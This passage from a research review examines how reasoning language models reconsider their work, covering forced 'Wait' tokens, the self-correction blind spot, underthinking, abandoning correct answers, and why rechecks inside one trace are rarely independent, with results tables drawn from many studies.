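Even the early gains might not reflect better reasoning. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (June 2025), Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues repeatedly added "Wait" to traces by three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose and then fell on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In one plot, it rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. The plots include traces that the software had cut short, so part of a rise could come from giving the model room to finish.

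Ghosal and colleagues propose that "Wait" makes a model's answers more varied, and that variety helps at first by accident. They illustrate this with answers spread along a line. Let v be the variance of the model's answers, d the distance from its average answer to the best one, and s the width of the region around the best answer that earns a reward. If both the answers and the reward follow bell curves, the expected reward is

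1 / √(2π(s² + v)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + v)))

With s = 1 and d = 3, the reward rises from about 0.030 at v = 1 to a peak of 0.081 at v = 8, then falls to 0.059 at v = 35. Widening the spread puts more answers in the rewarded region until too many land outside it. In general, the peak is at v = d² − s². If the average answer is already within s of the best one, extra variance only lowers the reward.

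To test the idea, they sampled several answers from the smallest model after each added "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. Entropy rose slightly while accuracy was improving and steeply once accuracy was falling.

The account of the decline is plausible, but the account of the gain is weaker. A close answer to a mathematics problem usually gets no credit, and a model that answers 398 to 17 × 24 will almost never hit 408 by changing its answer at random. Suppose the model always answers 398 at first, but answers 408 half the time after "Wait". Its answers have become more varied, but this could be because it checked its work and sometimes corrected the error. Entropy can rise through either random changes or real checking, so the rise does not show that the early improvement is an illusion.

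Their practical advice doesn't depend on the explanation. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a majority vote over independent traces was up to 22% more accurate than one prolonged trace. This is consistent with Mirzaei's comparisons of revision and repeated sampling at equal budgets.

### Errors a model could have caught

The best case for "Wait" is that it brings out an ability the model already has. The blind spot measured in *Self-Correction Bench* points that way. The same error, which might be as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, stands either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The blind spot is

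1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Ken Tsui tested 14 open-weight non-reasoning models on trivial questions, grade-school problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and solutions containing real mistakes by language models. Their average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that they recovered from errors in their own turn only about a third as often as from the same errors in the user's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

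Adding "Wait" immediately after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Evidently, the models could already fix many of these errors but needed a prompt to do so.

A model can have a small blind spot and still miss many errors. Suppose it corrects 60% of errors in the user's text and 21% of those in its own, which is a blind spot of 65%. If adding "Wait" raises the second figure to 56%, the blind spot falls to about 7%, but the model still misses 44% of the errors in its own turn. Every item also contains an error, so these figures cannot show how often, if at all, "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer.

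The results for natural errors are much less encouraging. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This sample is skewed toward hard mistakes, because it excludes any that the models had corrected along the way. But these are the mistakes that a forced recheck would need to catch. The models may lack the knowledge to recognize the ones they missed.

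#### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in several datasets used to fine-tune non-reasoning models contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the median reasoning trace contains 30 in one large collection and 170 in another. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, which supports the idea that a model can have the knowledge to correct an error without routinely using it.

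A second experiment examined activations in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tsui placed the same error in the model's turn and in the user's turn, and averaged the difference in activations at the error's last token. Shifting the activations along that direction, at that one token, led the models to correct errors in their own turn. The direction was similar across datasets, so it did not depend on the particular error. It did not explain the effect of "Wait", which worked through a nearly independent mechanism. The experiment also can't show whether the models respond to who wrote the text or to where it appears in the conversation, because the two always changed together.

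### Spontaneous changes and triggered ones

If models can correct themselves but rarely do so unprompted, triggered reconsideration should work better than spontaneous reconsideration. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared the two. The models they tested changed strategy spontaneously in about 6.3% of traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct in 2.6% of the traces with such a change and 16.4% of those without one.

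That gap is mostly an artifact of pooling three tasks. More than 80% of the strategy changes came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved whether it changed strategy or not. On MATH-500 alone, accuracy was 14.4% when the model changed strategy and 32.7% when it didn't. Holding the problem constant reduced the gap to about 8 points, so changing strategy was still associated with failure. In the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics traces, accuracy no longer clearly differed between the two groups.

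For the triggered version, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran each model a second time with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 8.41 points. The recovery and harm rates below come from their counts of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The last column gives the first-pass accuracy at which corrections and new errors would cancel out if the rates stayed the same.

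| Model | First pass (%) | Second pass (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Break-even first-pass accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23 | 23 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 61.1 | 34 | 17 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2 | 40.0 | 22 | 37 | 37 |

When made to keep thinking, Llama got worse and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 8 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B was as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, so it gained only because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Qwen2.5-7B is a better example of self-correction because it corrected wrong answers at twice the rate it spoiled right ones.

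#### What the uncertainty gate adds

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro recommend triggering reconsideration when the model is uncertain. But the 8.41-point gain has no such gate, because it covers every sample. In a larger set of runs on the same test, where the overall gain was 7.7 points, the most uncertain fifth gained 15.4 and the rest gained 5.8. The uncertain samples started at only 19.7% accuracy, so there were few right answers to lose.

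Applying the cue only to that fifth would therefore raise overall accuracy by about 3.1 points, compared with 7.7 for applying it to everything. For this model, the gate saves tokens but loses more than half of the accuracy gain.

The case for gating reconsideration by uncertainty is mixed. A gate would be more valuable for Llama, which loses accuracy when it reconsiders every answer. But when the analysis controlled for the problem and the first answer, higher uncertainty went with slightly lower second-pass accuracy in Llama and had no clear relationship with accuracy in either Qwen model. A smaller experiment with three other wordings of the cue found a strong positive relationship in the final version of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

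#### A second pass without a control

The experiment also lacks a second pass with neutral wording or no cue at all, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the word "Wait", how much from the instruction to work step by step, and how much from another chance to produce a complete, properly formatted answer. The last possibility matters because each pass had a 750-token limit.

That limit also makes the results a poor guide to long reasoning traces. In a side experiment with the same prompt format, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 54% on MATH-500, while Muennighoff and colleagues list its score as 97.3%. The set-up must have prevented the model from reasoning normally or from giving answers the scoring program accepted.

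### Contexts that shorten reasoning

Whether "Wait" helps may depend on why the model stopped. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found in *Reasoning Shift* that a model can stop for reasons unrelated to the problem. They gave five recent models the same questions alone and alongside irrelevant material, such as a long passage of Shakespeare or an earlier exchange about another problem. IMOAnswerBench is a set of 400 olympiad problems.

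| Model and test | Added context | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, IMOAnswerBench | Shakespeare | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | Shakespeare | 78.3 → 57.6 | 10,762 → 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPQA-Diamond | Earlier problem | 89.6 → 88.7 | 12,927 → 3,334 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, IMOAnswerBench | Earlier problem | 74.8 → 72.8 | 29,615 → 30,421 |

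Most traces became much shorter. Gemini's shrank by 74% and its accuracy fell by less than a point, while gpt-oss-120b's shrank by 66% and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points. How much reasoning can be removed without hurting accuracy evidently depends on the model.

Much of the missing text was reflection. When Qwen3-32B solved MATH-500 problems after the Shakespeare passage, its reasoning was 12% shorter up to the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite them in different contexts. The model ended the trace within those 64 tokens 21% of the time when given the problem alone, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so its quality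 can't explain the difference.

Budget forcing could restore the self-checks that the irrelevant context suppressed, but it may not fully restore accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues also report that the effectiveness of forced self-checks depends on the irrelevant context as well as on the trace. Long irrelevant text may therefore impair the checking itself.

### Models trained to a fixed budget

Training can also teach a model to stop early. Developers usually limit the length of a model's attempts during reinforcement learning to save money, and an attempt that hits the limit without an answer receives no reward. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects three small models. Qwen3.5-4B, trained on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, beat the original model by 34.8 points on AIME under that limit. With 64,000 tokens available, it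 scored 30.2 points lower than the original and wrote about 5,000 tokens per problem on average, compared with the original's 27,300.

Zavidnyi and colleagues then tried to undo this by forcing up to four "Waits" into each trace. At the 64,000-token limit, accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. They conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning, not just taught it to stop sooner.

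The token counts suggest a more limited conclusion, that blocking the end of a trace can make a model write more without making it do the kind of work its traces used to contain. Forcing added only about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens, or some 650 for each "Wait" if the software used all four. On AIME, the original model wrote 22,000 more tokens than the trained one. The trained model wrote a little more when forced, then stopped again, and never went back to reasoning at the original length.

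Under the 4,000-token limit, forcing the trained model to keep thinking lowered its AIME score by 36.1 points, presumably because the added reflection used up the space for an answer. The other half of budget forcing, which makes a model stop and answer, was far more useful there. The original model often reached the limit while still reasoning, and making it answer at that point raised its score by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 on GPQA-Diamond.

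### When a forced "Wait" helps

The most careful measurements of the effect come from Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano's *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025). They used the same three distilled models as Ghosal and colleagues, but had each model answer every AIME problem 64 times and blocked the end of each trace at most three times. They also trained a new token to replace "Wait", using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to adjust only that token's internal representation.

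The table gives accuracy with no forcing, with "Wait" and with the learned token. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks from outside mathematics.

| Test | Qwen 1.5B (%) | Qwen 7B (%) | Llama 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 → 80.1 → 83.7 | 88.8 → 91.7 → 94.9 | 78.4 → 84.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH-500 | 79.9 → 81.2 → 82.5 | 89.4 → 92.2 → 92.9 | 79.6 → 86.0 → 90.0 |
| BBH | 45.7 → 47.6 → 47.7 | 71.1 → 73.9 → 74.8 | 79.7 → 82.0 → 83.7 |
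| AIME 2024 | 23.9 → 23.9 → 24.1 | 46.1 → 47.2 → 46.8 | 35.7 → 38.4 → 41.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 → 23.5 → 22.4 | 36.4 → 36.8 → 36.1 | 29.3 → 30.3 → 30.3 |

"Wait" raised all three models' scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BBH by 1 to 7 points. On AIME, the test that made budget forcing famous, it did little for the Qwen models and somewhat more for Llama. AIME traces were already long, and the software ended any that reached 9,216 tokens, so there may often have been no room for another check. The learned token improved on "Wait" mainly where "Wait" had already raised scores.

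One example shows the learned token correcting a mistake on an easy problem that the model could solve. Qwen 1.5B had to find the weekly income from selling 252 eggs a day at $2 a dozen. It first got $7,938. After the learned token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the right answer, $294. In a comparable set of runs on GSM8K, 7% of answers were right only with the learned token and 2% were right only without it. On AIME, the two percentages were equal.

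The wording also mattered. "Critique your previous step and try again" left accuracy on GSM8K unchanged or slightly lower, even though it is a much more explicit request for a check than "Wait". "Wait" probably works better because these models were trained on traces in which that word often comes before a recheck.

Ringel and colleagues also found that the scoring method could reverse the result. When a program accepted only answers in the required format, "Wait" seemed to lower Qwen 1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9%. When another language model judged the badly formatted answers, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. The strict program also made the learned token's gain look like 14.8 points instead of 5.6, because training had taught the model to format its answers.

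A forced "Wait" is most likely to help when a model has stopped early on a problem within its ability, has made a slip it can recognize, and has tokens left to fix it. One to three uses seem to give most of the benefit. It is unlikely to help a model that has already gone over its work many times. It is risky for a model that is usually right, because even if it rarely turns a correct answer wrong, those new errors can outnumber the repairs. Using the same number of tokens on a second, independent trace is an alternative worth testing.

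## Abandoning correct lines of reasoning

A model forced to keep thinking sometimes abandons a correct answer. Reasoning models also do this without being forced, and they sometimes drop a promising approach before it produces an answer. In both cases, the trace shows the model reconsidering its work, as self-correction requires, but the reconsideration makes the result worse.

### Switching before an approach is finished

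In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for dropping promising approaches too soon. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics and science questions. They used another language model to split each trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "alternatively", but only where it judged that the approach had changed. On AIME 2024, wrong responses contained 225% more tokens and 418% more switches of approach than right ones. Difficulty alone could produce that pattern, since a model that can't solve a problem will try many approaches.

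To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues checked whether any abandoned thought could have led to the right answer. They gave two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each thought along with the correct answer, and had each model rate its confidence that it could solve the problem from that thought. They counted a thought as correct if either model gave it the top rating. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

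The underthinking score measures how much text came after it:

score = average over wrong responses of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens)

A wrong response of 8,000 tokens whose first correct thought ends at token 2,000 scores 0.75. In the paper's main example, QwQ's first correct thought, that two equations resembled those of ellipses, ended at token 411. The response then went through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess, so it scored 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A response with no correct thought scores zero because it has no correct line of reasoning to abandon.

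| Test | Model | Accuracy (%) | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3 | 0.58 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5 | 0.65 |
| GPQA-Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6 | 0.48 |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2 | 0.59 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7 | 0.65 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 0.37 |

The stronger model scored worse on two tests and better on the third, though its AIME score comes from only eight wrong answers.

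Mistakes by the judging models could account for much of this. In a trial on 90 final thoughts, they accepted 18% of the wrong ones. At that rate, if their mistakes were independent (they probably aren't), a response with six thoughts, all wrong, would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges accept, and a response with 25 would have a 99% chance. So frequent switching can raise the score even if every thought is wrong.

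### Making it harder to switch

Wang and colleagues then directly discouraged the model from switching thoughts. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the raw scores of words such as "alternatively", which cuts their odds about twentyfold. They tuned these settings on older AIME problems. The figures below are averages over 32 responses per problem, without and with the penalty.

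| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 (hardest level) | 83.1 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, which is some evidence that models switch too early. But the largest gain came where switching fell least. The penalty also seemed to reduce underthinking, with QwQ's score on AIME falling from 0.41 to 0.36, but this version of the score counts right answers as zero, so it tends to fall when accuracy rises. Among wrong answers alone, the score fell only from about 0.66 to 0.64. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

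The penalty helped less in a later test. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to four models on mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 62.1% to 58.3%. They argue that a blanket penalty also blocks switches the model needs.

They instead train the model to persist selectively. They give the model a problem and one thought it had abandoned, and suppress words such as "wait" and "but" until it reaches an answer. If that answer is right, they train the model to prefer this continuation to what it originally wrote after the thought. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points, with 19 to 35% fewer tokens. Most of Qwen3-8B's gain came from the programming test, where its accuracy rose 11.4 points. However, NoWait, the word-blocking method described earlier, raised accuracy there by 8.5 points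 without any training.

Training a model to persist could also make it stick with bad ideas. Peng and colleagues tested this by having models continue from first thoughts that another model had judged wrong. After training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B did so in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. The training did not reduce their ability to recover from a bad start, although they still failed about three quarters of the time.

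*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains, of 4 to 11 points on AIME 2024 and 10 to 23 on AIME 2025. Each time one of the five tested models switches approach, a separate scoring model rates the abandoned thought. If the rating is high, the software returns the tested model to that thought and tells it to explore further. Because this feedback is external, the gains suggest how valuable a good judge of half-finished ideas would be, not what a model can do alone. The size of the gains is also doubtful. The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 responses, but every AIME score with the method corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, as if it came from a single run.

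### Doubting a right answer

Models also reject answers they have already worked out correctly, which is harder to justify than dropping an unfinished approach whose outcome is still unclear. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a study of models that store their weights at reduced precision, puts rejecting a correct answer in its own category, separate from logic and arithmetic errors.

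*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the doubt to a quick guess the model makes when it reads the question. For instance, when DeepSeek-R1 counts the letter r in "strawberry", it first guesses two. It then correctly reasons that there are three, but writes "Wait" and starts to doubt the count.

Dang and colleagues estimated such guesses by having models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, and measured how far these answers were from the one the model reached by reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on letter counting, logic questions and AIME problems. Traces were 21 to 43% longer on the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the reasoned answer.

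Harder questions could cause both the conflict and the extra text. Dang and colleagues found evidence against this in the letter-counting and logic tasks, where the text before the first answer was about equally long whatever the level of conflict, and the extra text came afterwards. The AIME result is less convincing because conflict there is the numerical distance between guess and answer, so a problem whose answer is in the hundreds will tend to count as high-conflict.

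#### Removing the question

Dang and colleagues ran two causal tests on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one, they deleted the question from the context as soon as the model stated its first answer, then let the model continue from its own reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy, question kept → removed (%) | Reduction in text after the first answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 93.8 → 93.2 | 31 |
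| Letter counting, Chinese | 73.4 → 72.9 | 36 |
| KnowLogic (logic) | 27.2 → 29.3 | 33 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 → 66.7 | 54 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 → 46.7 | 34 |

The AIME gains are one problem in one case and three in the other. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvements on harder tasks largely to traces that had previously got stuck in repetition.

This shows that much of the later reflection depended on seeing the question, but not that a guess caused it. A model without the question also has less to check its answer against, and might stop for that reason. They also found that the model's attention to the question rises to more than four times its usual level when a reflection begins, which is ambiguous in the same way. They suggest that rereading the question revives the guess, but a careful check would also involve rereading it.

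#### Injecting a bias

The other test keeps the question the same and changes the model's guess. Dang and colleagues took the 500 letter-counting questions where the guess and the reasoning had agreed most. For each one, they fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a false answer, then asked the question. For the 500 questions where the two had conflicted most, they used the true answer instead. They trained the control models on statements about other questions.

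| Injected answer | Tokens, control → injected | Accuracy, control → injected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False | 355.5 → 454.9 | 89.5 → 83.4 |
| True | 600.8 → 412.1 | 67.0 → 76.6 |

A false guess lengthened the reasoning by 28% and a true one shortened it by 31%. This is good evidence that the guess itself affects how much the model reflects, at least for one 14-billion-parameter model counting letters. It is less clear how often the extra reflection overturned a correct count, because the model may sometimes have just repeated the answer it had been trained on.

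*TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. Some models worked out the correct solution but then returned to their original, wrong belief. They also tended to invent evidence for that belief, especially when they had found a correct alternative or had reasoned for longer.

### Why later solutions may be worse

After finishing one solution, a reasoning model often works out another. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors") that the first solution is usually the best. They compared first and later solutions by Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models (7, 32 and 70 billion) on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Excluding cases where both the first and the later solutions were right, 75 to 83% stayed wrong, 13 to 21% went from right to wrong, and 1 to 7%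 went from wrong to right.

Jiang and colleagues present the 13 to 21% figure as the probability that later solutions mislead the model. But the figure excludes correct answers that stayed correct, so it isn't a harm rate. The recovery rate, which doesn't depend on those cases, works out to only 1 to 8%.

If the figures describe final answers, then given Qwen3-8B's final accuracy of 61.1% on AIME 2025, the later solutions would have spoiled about 10% of the right first answers and lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Stopping early should then recover most of that loss, but when Jiang and colleagues did so, accuracy rose only to 61.3%. Across seven models and five tests, early stopping alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points, though it saved 30 to 64% of the tokens. Their software stops once repeated trial answers agree, which may not happen immediately after the first solution.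 The figures also warrant some caution, because Jiang and colleagues report averaging three runs on 30 problems, which cannot produce a score of 61.3%.

Kang and colleagues found small gains from reasoning after the first answer. These results suggest that later solutions are mostly wasted text rather than a serious threat to accuracy.

#### How errors multiply

The "forest" describes how errors spread within a solution. If a model writes 17 × 4 = 58 and uses it to get 398, the 58 is the root of a tree and the 398 is its child. Jiang and colleagues used language models to find the errors in Qwen3-8B's traces and link each to the earlier error that caused it. On AIME 2025, first solutions averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, and later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, first solutions averaged 1.1 trees with 2.1 errors each. The model gets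 94% of those problems right, so many of the flagged errors must have been harmless or not errors.

When the experimenters corrected a later error but left its source in place, the source soon produced a new error in 84% of cases. When they corrected the root error of a tree that had already formed, the tree ended up with 42% as many errors as it did in an uncorrected copy of the trace. Later solutions have the earlier errors in their context, which could explain why they go wrong more often.

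Early errors also became harder to fix as the trace went on. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error. The model properly corrected 67% of the errors during its first solution but fewer than 5% during later ones, when it usually changed the wording and continued with the same faulty logic.

In another test, they took solutions that had reached the correct answer, cut them at various points and generated 100 new endings from each cut. The new endings were wrong 0.7% of the time for first solutions and 18% for later ones. Part of that gap probably reflects problem difficulty, because later solutions exist only for problems where the model kept going after its first solution.

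### When turning back pays

Models abandon both good and bad reasoning, and *When Does In-Context Search Help?* uses a mathematical model of repeated attempts in one context to analyze when turning back is worthwhile. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, a fresh attempt succeeds about once in 800 tries. With 60 steps, it succeeds about once in 650,000. Turning back can do far better if the model finds its earliest error, because rejecting that step rules out everything built on it. For example, rejecting 17 × 4 = 58 rules out every answer that uses it, not just the answer 398.

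The theory makes four main assumptions:

- At every point on a correct path, the model gives a correct next step a probability of at least γ.
- Once the same earliest error has appeared in m failed attempts, reflection identifies it with a probability of at least p.
- Each time reflection marks a step as wrong, the model becomes less likely to take it again, by a factor set by η.
- The model never resumes from a point that includes a step it has already marked as wrong.

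Let n be the number of steps and W the largest number of options at each step. Then, apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ is at most

nWm + (nW / pη) × log(1/γ) + (1/p²) × log(1/δ)

With the other quantities fixed, this grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of fresh attempts can grow exponentially. p does not have to be high, but it must not shrink exponentially as problems get longer. At 10%, the middle term is ten times what it would be if reflection always found the earliest error, and the last term is a hundred times as large.

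Reflection is much less useful when it finds errors late. If it marks only errors in the second half of a 40-step solution until it has eliminated them all, the chance of taking the right first step stays the same for about a million attempts. Even a delay of up to four steps in locating an error multiplies the main term by 121 when each step has three options.

The theory also assumes that the search ends as soon as a correct solution appears, so the model never abandons a correct final answer, much as in the early revision experiments that used an answer key to decide when to stop. An extension of the theory allows reflection to mark some correct steps as wrong, but the search still stops at the first complete correct solution. The theory explains when turning back from a failed attempt is worthwhile, but not how the model would detect that the attempt had failed.

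The supporting tests are small. In one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct looked for a single planted error in artificial arithmetic chains and linear equations. It often picked the earliest wrong step and sometimes a later one. Because every trace contained an error, the test could not show whether the model would wrongly reject correct work. Other tests used the 30 AIME 2025 problems and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Most stretches of text between one "Wait" and the next barely changed the chance of success. Some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

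Real models often resume reasoning from a point they have already rejected. With ordinary random sampling, 48% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed AIME 2025 traces repeatedly returned to such a point, compared with 38% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 28% for a 14-billion-parameter one. When the models always chose the most probable token, the shares were 83%, 52% and 44%.

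## Repeating a calculation versus checking it another way

A model can repeat a calculation many times without testing whether it fits the problem. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives an example from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18. The model instead wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are correct, so redoing them would give $82 every time. Comparing the 41 eggs sold with the 16 laid would have exposed the mistake.

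### Kinds of check

| Check | Applied to the $82 | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating | "So she makes $82." | A miscopied number at most | Everything else |
| Recomputing by the same route | 16 × 3 = 48, and so on | Arithmetic slips | Wrong plans and misreadings |
| Substituting the answer back | $82 at $2 each means 41 eggs. Adding the 7 she used makes 48, not 16. | Slips and wrong plans | Misreadings, and further solutions the model overlooked |
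| Using a second method | She used 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, so 9 remain, worth $18. | Slips and wrong plans | A misreading that both methods share |
| Testing a special case | If she ate no eggs, the model's formula would give 2 × (16 × 0 − 0 − 4) = −$8. | A formula that is wrong in general | A formula that happens to work in that case |
| Seeking a counterexample | Could she make $82 at all? All 16 eggs would bring in only $32. | False general claims and impossible answers | Wrong answers that are possible |

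*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) also lists a check on units and size, which can catch an answer given in minutes when it should be in hours.

Recomputing is easy but misses many errors. Hegde extracted the equations from LLaMA-2-7B-chat's solutions to GSM8K problems and found that 67.1% of the wrong solutions contained no false equation, so even perfect recomputation would have missed them. The model solved only 27.8% of the test questions, and stronger models will make different proportions of each kind of error. They may not be easier to check this way, though, since recomputing can't expose most of the errors that the strongest model in Li's experiment made.

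### What passing a check is worth

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and any check passes 98% of the right answers. If recomputation repeats the error 80% of the time, 160 wrong answers pass along with 784 right ones, so 17% of the answers that pass are wrong. If a different method passes only 5% of the wrong answers, 10 pass along with 784 right ones, so 1.3% of the answers that pass are wrong.

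In general, if e is the share of first answers that are wrong, f the share of wrong answers that pass and s the share of right answers that pass, an answer that passes is still wrong with probability

e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × s)

The two checks treat right answers identically, so they differ only in f. Independence matters because a check is useful to the extent that it can fail when the answer is wrong, and a check that tends to repeat the original mistake will usually pass a wrong answer.

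Repeating the calculation doesn't make up for this. Even if each recomputation had an independent 20% chance of exposing the error, an answer would have to pass 15 in a row to give as much assurance as passing one check by the different method. By then, about a quarter of the right answers would have failed at least once. In practice, a model that has repeated an error once will probably repeat it again, so later recomputations add even less.

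### Why checks in the same trace are rarely independent

A model that checks its answer later in the same trace still has that answer in its context. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters. In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions about the draft, and then revises it.

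They compared several versions using Llama 65B, an open-weight model from 2023. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together with the draft in view, much as it would in a reasoning trace. In the two-step version, it answers the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft and gives each question its own prompt. The tests included 56 requests for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, and a set of short biographies. An automated checker scored the facts in the biographies.

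| Version | Draft in view while answering? | Listed names that were right (%) | Biography facts that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | | 17 | 55.9 |
| Joint | Yes | 29 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | No | 36 | |
| Factored | No | 32 | 63.7 |
| Factored, then an explicit comparison with the draft | No | | 71.4 |

Checking improved the results even when the model could see its draft, and hiding the draft improved them further. Only about 17% of the names in the model's draft lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. The wording of a question could also reveal the draft's answer. On a harder set of lists, the factored version reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

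The two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. A fresh prompt also can't remove something false that the model has learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without outside data, the method may confirm wrong answers.

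Two calculations can also share an assumption while looking very different. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. It calculated seven counts twice, once in Python from the source files and once by querying a database. The two methods agreed on all seven, but three were wrong. One of these was the number of objects that were still in orbit according to one catalogue but not the other. Both calculations gave 932, but a later check against the objects' full histories gave 220. Both had used the same list of status codes and treated any code not on it as "still in orbit". For the spacecraft Gemini 8, one catalogue ended its record at a docking and the other recorded the landing, so the program counted a disagreement that did not exist.

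Rovai then showed the faulty code to Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 and asked for a second calculation. In most of the trials, the prompt asked for an independent one or forbade sharing code with the original. Of the 75 programs, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 whose prompts also contained the catalogue's own definitions of the codes. Only one program would have exposed the fault, because it stopped at codes it had not classified. This was a single coding task without tools, but it resembles a recheck in a trace because the models could see the first calculation. Their programs had new names and comments and would have looked independent to a reviewer.

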